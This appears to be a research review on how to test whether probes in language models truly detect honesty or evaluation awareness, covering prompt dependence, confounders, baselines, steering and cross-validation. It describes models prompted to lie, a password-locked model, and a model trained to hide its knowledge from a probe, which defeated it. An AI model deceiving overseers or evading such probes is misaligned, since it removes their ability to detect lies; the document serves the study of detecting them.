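All these comparisons assume that a probe's score describes the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested that assumption for evaluation awareness, an internal signal that the model is being tested. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether this signal grows or shrinks with model size.

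The usual probe is a difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. But there are many ways to announce a test. Noël wrote six prompts of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, all with the same task text, then scored the resulting directions on 400 other prompts using four Qwen2.5 models.

The three pairs in the table differ only in the ordinary-use prompt. They share a test prompt that describes a trial monitored by human supervisors. Each score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer, and the correlation is with the logarithm of model size.

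| Ordinary-use prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The signal grew with size on the first prompt and shrank on the third, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on which prompt they chose. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15.

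With only four models, an extreme correlation can easily arise by chance. But when Noël split the 400 test prompts into halves, each pair's trend in one half closely matched its trend in the other, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. The trends therefore depend largely on the prompt pair. Both positive and negative correlations also appeared among six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

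### Splitting the variance

Noël measured how much each choice matters by dividing the variation in the scores into parts called variance components. Suppose model A scores 0.30 with one prompt pair and 0.28 with another, while model B scores 0.20 and 0.18. The models' averages lie 0.05 from the overall mean of 0.24, and the prompt pairs' averages lie 0.01 from it. The choice of model therefore accounts for 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.01²), or 96%, of the variance.

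Now suppose A scores 0.30 on the first prompt and 0.20 on the second, while B scores 0.20 and 0.30. Both models and both prompts average 0.25, so neither the choice of model nor the choice of prompt explains any variance by itself. All of the variance comes from their interaction, because which model scores higher depends on the prompt.

Noël's data resemble the second case. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance, and much of the rest came from the interaction between model and prompt. The reliability of a comparison between models is

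$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mp}^2/k+\sigma_{mi}^2/n+\sigma_r^2/(kn)},$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance due to the model, $\sigma_{mp}^2$ and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ are its interactions with prompts and with test items, and $\sigma_r^2$ is what remains. The study uses $k$ prompt pairs and $n$ blocks of test items. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.80. With one prompt pair and one block, it was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because they do nothing to shrink $\sigma_{mp}^2$. Adding unlimited prompt pairs to the four blocks Noël used would raise it to 0.54.

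The 0.8% figure comes from four closely related models with at most 7 billion parameters each, and it would probably be higher for a more varied group. The magnitudes differed in the other two families, but reliability with a single prompt pair never exceeded 0.263.

Details of the analysis also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average over. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance. Cooney found a similar problem in lie detection, where the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released set the threshold from scores for individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this cut the share of role-play lies their probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

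### Would truth probes behave the same way?

Noël notes that researchers build truth directions by the same method, but Noël didn't test any truth directions. The worry applies most directly to probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions, because any other difference between the instructions also enters the direction. In Marks and Tegmark's data, true and false statements share a template, so whatever the template adds equally to both averages cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Wording can still matter, since Poulis and colleagues found that putting an instruction around the statements rotated the truth direction.

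The AUROCs behind Noël's three examples are also all within 0.25 of chance, whereas many truth probes score close to 1 on simple statements. Scores that high leave little room for the prompt to change how the models rank. Prompt choice could matter much more in transfer tests, where scores are often between 0.5 and 0.7.

Cooney's results allow a rough check of whether the model matters. Cooney retrained the instruction probe on a more varied set of prompt pairs and tested it on the same lies. Some models' scores changed considerably, with Qwen3.5 27B falling from 0.95 to 0.82 and Qwen3.6 27B rising from 0.84 to 0.92. But across the 32 models with both scores, the old and new scores correlate at 0.78. Scores from the original instruction probe and the "did you lie?" probe correlate at 0.64. So how well a probe detects prompted lies depends substantially on the model, unlike in Noël's experiment.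 Part of the agreement may come from the shared test set, and Cooney's models differ from one another far more than Noël's do. A full test would vary the lies and the test prompts as well as the training prompts.

### Models that outsiders can't probe

Almost all the evidence on truth probes comes from models with downloadable weights, mostly with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Cooney's comparison goes well beyond that range, but only for prompted lies. Outside researchers can't check whether the results hold for companies' strongest closed models, because training a probe requires activations that the companies don't release. A little evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which published work by Rowan Wang and colleagues in 2025. Cooney reports that they found instruction probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A result from one model can't show whether the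 model's capability, its training or something else was responsible.

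## What would a sound test of an honesty representation control for?

A sound test would control for anything that lets a probe separate honest replies from dishonest ones without detecting honesty. This includes the wording of the replies, the probability the model assigns to them, the instructions in the prompt, and luck in choosing a layer. Each control below comes from published work, but none of the studies described so far uses all of them. The test described here uses mostly simple facts, such as where cities are, and measures whether a probe can distinguish replies that match the model's beliefs from replies that contradict them.

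### Checking what the model believes

A researcher can't tell a lie from an honest mistake without knowing what the model believes. To check, Von Klinski and colleagues ask each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt, with random sampling, and keep only the questions the model gets right every time. A model that guesses on a yes–no question passes only 3% of the time. But a model that answers correctly 80% of the time passes 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the check lets through many weakly held beliefs. Twenty samples would cut that 33% to about 1%.

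A test that uses only one wording can't show whether a model's belief holds under another. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tests each fact in many formats, including paraphrases and fill-in-the-blank sentences, to separate a change of belief from the effect of one template. For multiple-choice questions, Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, rotates the options through every position and counts a fact as known only if the model picks the right one each time. This rules out a model that always chooses A, which would be right in only one of the four orders.

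Most of the test should use facts the model gets right every time, so its belief matches the gold label. A smaller set should use its stable mistakes, such as always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, to separate belief from the gold label. Stable mistakes are scarce. If a model is consistently wrong on 5% of questions, finding 150 such mistakes takes about 3,000 questions.

### Sixteen combinations

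Four properties of a reply have often varied along with truth:

- **Polarity:** the reply is affirmative or negated.
- **Probability:** after this prompt, the model finds the reply more or less probable than its opposite.
- **Compliance:** the reply obeys or breaks an instruction.
- **Speaker's belief:** the reply agrees with or contradicts what the speaking character believes.

Four properties with two values each make 16 combinations. If each combination contains as many true replies as false ones, no property, alone or together with others, predicts whether a reply is true. With 150 facts, each written once as a true reply and once as a false reply in every combination, the test has 4,800 replies.

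Common datasets cover little of this. The table shows where their true replies fall, based mainly on how von Klinski and colleagues describe the data. In the "ordered" questions, the model must always give the wrong answer.

| True reply | Obeys, agrees with speaker | Obeys, contradicts speaker | Disobeys, agrees with speaker | Disobeys, contradicts speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, more probable | plain statements | empty | empty | empty |
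| Affirmative, less probable | empty | empty | ordered questions | personas |
| Negated, more probable | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Negated, less probable | negated statements | empty | empty | personas |

Negated statements are in the last row because Marks and Tegmark measured negative correlations between truth and probability, but another model or a chat format could move them up a row. The tests with Nora and with square brackets belong in the second and third columns, and their rows depend on the model's probabilities. Even if both tests fill new cells, nine cells will still be empty.

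True and false replies in these datasets usually also differ in probability, compliance and agreement with the speaker. In plain statements, for example, any of the three properties predicts the label. Mixing plain statements with an equal number of persona replies makes each property match truth half the time, which is enough to cancel it in a difference-of-means probe. But the three properties still vary together, so if the probe fails on personas, the researcher can't tell which one caused the failure.

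Von Klinski and colleagues' training data is less balanced than that. It contains equal parts affirmative statements, negated statements and ordered questions, so the compliant reply is the true one in two-thirds of the data. The assistant also speaks for itself throughout, so a true reply never contradicts the speaker's belief. Their probe still passed the test with Nora, so an imbalance doesn't guarantee failure.

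Filling an empty cell takes a contrived prompt. Suppose the prompt tells the model to play Nora, who thinks Paris is in Japan, and to answer in square brackets, but the worked examples give true answers in round brackets. The reply "(Paris is in France)" is then true and probably the more likely one, but it disobeys the instruction and contradicts Nora's belief. To get a false reply that shares the other properties, the researcher can write a second prompt in which Nora thinks Paris is in France and the worked examples give false answers in round brackets. The matching reply is "(Paris is in Japan)". The researcher should include both replies after each prompt, so that the prompt alone doesn't reveal whether the reply is true, and should measure the replies' probabilities instead of assuming them.

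Even with this design, an overall AUROC doesn't separate the effect of truth from that of a confounder. Suppose a probe adds 1 to the score of a true reply and subtracts 1 from a false one, then adds 2 if the reply is the more probable one and subtracts 2 if it isn't. True replies score 3 or −1, and false ones 1 or −3. The overall AUROC is 0.75, which suggests a decent truth probe. But the AUROC for improbable true replies against probable false ones is 0, because the true replies all score lower. Among replies that are equally probable, it is 1. The researcher should report all three figures for each property, because the second reveals the confounder and the third shows that a truth signal exists as well.

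### Lies that researchers can confirm

The researcher has to supply many of these replies, because a model seldom writes an improbable one. A probe could do well on supplied text and still miss the model's own lies, so the test also needs a set of lies that the model wrote itself. It is easy to get a model to say false things, but difficult to confirm that it was lying.

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. One reason is that behaviour that looks deceptive can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish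 strategic deception from a reflex, researchers have to change the situation, for instance by making the target openly sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

A sound test would also control for role-play. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and facial expression, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger, newer models rated most of them unlikely.

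A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, though Gemini almost always abandoned the MASK characters when told to stop role-playing. A benchmark that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore mislabel a sincere statement.

The belief check can't settle these cases because it measures belief outside the situation in which the model lies. Inside that situation, a model that is keeping up a lie will also answer follow-up questions falsely, so the researcher has to assume that the model's belief is the same in both situations.

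Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this and find that none is enough by itself:

- **Reading the model's written reasoning** can confirm a lie, but every lie the model doesn't spell out gets the label "honest". A probe could then succeed by detecting talk of deception.
- **Training a false belief into the model** still leaves the researcher to check that the model holds it.
- **Studying agents** helps because actions can contradict words, but realistic tasks also offer more innocent explanations for what the model did.
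- **Targeting known falsehoods instead of intent** makes examples easier to collect, though questions about role-play and belief remain.

The last option suits a test of honesty, as opposed to strategic deception, because a reflexive falsehood still counts as dishonest if the model believes otherwise. But some controls are not yet possible. Researchers can't verify what a model believes during a sustained lie. They also can't fully separate its belief from the answer it would give to a neutral question, because the belief check defines belief by that answer. And they can balance only the confounders they have thought of.

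### Baselines

A probe's high accuracy means little unless the researcher knows how accurate it could be without detecting honesty. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced one way to find this out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

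| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first two probes look equally good on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise far more. The best layer also depends on the measure used. Layer 1 has higher accuracy and layer 2 has higher selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read in layer 1.

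The equivalent control task for a truth test gives each city a random label that applies to every sentence about it. If the test cities never appear in training, the probe can't have learned their labels and should score 50%. A higher score would mean that information about the cities has leaked across the split, which is mainly what this control checks for.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A probe that beats the control may therefore still be using some other real property of the text.

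A different kind of shuffle can test whether a probe relies on a property the researcher has already identified. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position to predict them. A test of truth probes could likewise shuffle labels within each template. Suppose 80% of the replies in template A are true and 20% of those in template B, with equal numbers in each. After the shuffle, a probe that detects only the template still has an AUROC of 0.80. If a probe trained on the original labels scores 0.90, it beats that baseline by only 0.10.

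**A text-only classifier** shows how well wording alone can predict whether an answer is truthful. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic regression on six features of the answer, without the question. The features covered only negation, hedging, length and word variety. Both answers to each question were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

| Dataset | AUROC from six surface features |
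|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical answers) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |

Most of the surface-feature signal on TruthfulQA comes from negation, because the right answer often denies a misconception. A test for length alone, like the one Cho and colleagues used, would miss this. Surface features don't fully explain probe scores above 0.9, but they raise the TruthfulQA baseline from 0.5 to about 0.7.

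Namjoo and colleagues then removed the answer pairs that most reinforced these patterns, refitting the classifier along the way and restoring any pair that did no harm. That left 476 of 790 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528. The cleaned set is balanced for these six features, but not necessarily for others. A more powerful text classifier would catch more patterns, but it might also draw on knowledge of the facts. Namjoo and colleagues cite work in which a fine-tuned language model reached 83% on TruthfulQA from the answers alone, and some of that accuracy probably came from such knowledge.

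When the model writes its own answers, a classifier can also predict the label from the question alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) therefore scores each probe by how far it beats the strongest of four classifiers given only the question and facts about it, such as its topic and expected difficulty. The probe predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat this baseline by 2.4 percentage points on 784 questions, but did 2.5 points worse than the baseline on obscure questions. The advantage was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probe beat the baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. Kazei also notes that taking the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines slightly favours the probe, so a margin of a point or two may not be a real advantage.

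To control for **answer probability**, researchers should add up the probabilities of all the ways of wording an answer and fit the best threshold on the training data. They should also fit a classifier to the output and the probe together. In a model that answers properly only when given a password, Dingeto's probe detected hidden knowledge with an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.845 for features of the output. Combining them gave 0.929, so the activations contained information that the output features missed.

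**A direction with no relevant content** shows what the whole procedure yields by chance. Noël built such directions for evaluation awareness by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging:

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i=\pm1.$$

In a truth test, $a_i$ and $b_i$ would be the activations for the true and false replies in pair $i$. The flips destroy the meaning of the direction but keep the prompts, the averaging and the search over layers. In Noël's data, the AUROCs of the resulting directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as those published for the real direction. A classifier that only counted words could separate the test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, so almost any direction related to their format would have separated them too.

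### Splitting the data

A random split could put "Paris is in France" in the training set and "Paris is not in France" in the test set. A sound test would keep all replies about one fact in the same set. It would also hold out whole templates, domains (such as chemistry or history) and situations (such as persona prompts or orders to lie), because each kind of holdout rules out a different shortcut. Success in a new domain doesn't rule out that the probe depends on the template, and success in a new template doesn't rule out that it depends on the model being sincere.

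In Dingeto's transfer tests, a direction fitted on questions about hazardous knowledge picked the right option in 81.5% of MMLU questions and 90.0% of questions from a school science test. The subjects differ, but every question is multiple choice, so these results don't show whether the direction would work on ordinary statements.

For each domain, the researcher should compare three probes trained on equal amounts of data. With five domains and 1,000 training examples, these are:

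| Probe | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Own domain | 1,000 from the target domain |
| Joint | 200 from each of the five domains |
| Leave-one-out | 250 from each of the other four |

If the training sets differ in size, a joint probe might score higher just because it was trained on more data. Jayabahu does not rule this out for probes trained on both allies and rivals.

The researcher should also apply one frozen probe to every condition and report its results beside those of probes retrained for each condition, using the same test items.

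Both need a positive control, which is an easy case that a working probe must pass. For this reason, Sturgeon and colleagues tested their plain-text probe on ordinary statements in a chat format, where it scored close to the AUROC of about 0.98 reached by probes trained in that format. If a probe fails on "Paris is in France" after a persona prompt unrelated to geography, its failure on the persona's beliefs is little evidence about belief.

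Comparing models takes more prompts. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would need about nine prompt pairs, on the generous assumption that models really differ as much as their published scores do.

### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Calling a probe's direction a representation of honesty requires evidence that the model uses the direction, as well as evidence that a probe can read it. Dingeto added a probe's direction to the activations of a wrong answer option, and Gemma-2-9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time. Random directions of the same size had this effect 0.5% of the time, and a direction that favours the option's letter had no effect. The letter comparison is needed because adding the probe's direction could otherwise work just by making the model more likely to write "B".

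The researcher should choose the layer for steering separately from the layer for detection. Bajwa and Poesio found that the layer where steering works best can come well before the one where detection works best, so a failure to steer at the detection layer doesn't rule out success at an earlier one.

### More than two answers

Dingeto's method adapts a police technique, the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the one the suspect recognises. In the version for language models, the direction is the average difference between the right option and its decoys on questions the model knows:

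$$w=\frac1{|K|}\sum_{q\in K}\Big(x_{q,\text{right}}-\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j\neq\text{right}}x_{q,j}\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the set of known questions, $k$ is the number of options and $x_{q,j}$ is the activation at the last token of option $j$. On a new question, the model is taken to recognise the option that scores highest along $w$.

Using four answer options instead of two stops a probe from finding the truth just by reversing a planned lie, as it could in Long and colleagues' true–false test. If the probe detects that the model plans to lie by naming "Lyon" as the capital of France, three options remain, and a guess among them is right only a third of the time. One of Dingeto's probes reached 98.5% on a two-option task but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on lies.

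Recognition accuracy was 70% to 87% in eight models instructed to hide what they knew. For questions the models didn't know, it was 28% to 40%. This is a fairer baseline than the 25% expected by chance, because wording or partial knowledge seems to help a little. The results are good evidence that the signal doesn't just reflect the answer a model plans to give. They are weaker evidence about models that resist having their knowledge detected. When Dingeto trained one model to hide the signal, recognition accuracy fell to the level for unknown questions, while the model kept its abilities.

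### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

Nested cross-validation keeps the choice of layer separate from the final score:

1. Divide the facts into five groups and set one aside.
2. Use only the other four groups to train probes at every layer, and choose the layer that does best in cross-validation among them.
3. Train a probe at that layer on all four groups and score it on the group set aside.
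4. Repeat for each of the five groups and average the scores.

The chosen layer may differ from round to round, and that variation is worth reporting. Skipping this kind of separation can change a study's conclusion. Dingeto first reported that a fixed direction could still read the model trained to hide its knowledge, with 68.1% accuracy. When Dingeto kept the training and test questions separate, accuracy fell to 36.7%, about the level for unknown questions, and Dingeto retracted the claim.

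A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce such a score. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, as Vicidomini did, and compares the real score with the best layer's score from each shuffle. If 19 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. If the researcher also searched over tokens or types of probe, they should repeat that search for each shuffle.

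Failing to beat the shuffles doesn't prove that a signal is absent. After Dingeto used an unlearning method to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, recognition was 30.0%, compared with 33.9% for unknown questions (p = 0.086). Two further checks make it credible that the signal was absent. The same readout scored 75.1% on a positive control, so it was working, and a separate test put the gap between the two recognition rates within a small margin of zero.

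### How precise is an AUROC?

With $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false items, a standard approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ as

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For an AUROC of 0.75 with 150 items in each class, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643. The numerator is 0.19 + 5.59 + 11.97 = 17.75 and the denominator is 22,500, so the standard error is 0.028 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.80. Two such scores from separate test sets must differ by about 0.08 before the difference is clear, and many papers interpret smaller gaps. With only 75 items in each class, the standard error rises to 0.040.

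The formula assumes independent items, but replies about the same fact aren't independent, so the researcher should calculate the interval by resampling whole facts. In the design with 4,800 replies, each of the 16 combinations has 150 items per class, which is enough to detect a large failure in one combination but not a small one. Comparisons that pool eight combinations are more precise, though they still rest on only 150 facts.

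### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The researcher should write down how each pattern of scores will be interpreted before seeing any of them, because almost any pattern can be explained afterwards. In the table, "success" means that the 95% interval lies above both the strongest baseline and the threshold from the permutation test. "Chance" means that the whole interval lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and "reversal" means that the whole interval lies below 0.4. Any other result is inconclusive.

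| Pattern of results | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The probe does no better than the text-only classifier | No evidence of anything beyond wording |
| It beats the text-only classifier but adds nothing to answer probability | It may read the activations correctly, but the output already contains the information |
| Success overall, but reversal when true replies lack a property and false ones have it | The probe relies more on that property than on truth |
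| Reversal against the gold label on the model's stable mistakes | It tracks the model's belief or its usual answer, not the facts |
| Frozen probe at chance, retrained probe succeeds | Truth is still decodable, but along a direction that the frozen probe misses |
| Frozen and retrained probes at chance, positive control succeeds | Truth is not linearly decodable at that layer and token in that situation |
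| Positive control fails too | The format or the place of reading is at fault, and the test says nothing about belief |
| Joint probe succeeds, leave-one-out probe at chance | One direction fits every domain, but it may be a sum of separate signals |
| Leave-one-out probe succeeds on new domains, templates and situations | The domains share a signal, which is either truth or a confounder nobody has balanced |
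| Success on supplied replies, chance on the model's own lies | The probe judges text it is given and is not a lie detector, unless the lies are mislabelled |
| Success throughout, but steering does no more than random directions | The information is readable, with no evidence that the model uses this direction |
| Success throughout, and steering beats its controls | Good evidence of a representation of belief that can expose lies, except in models trained to hide it |
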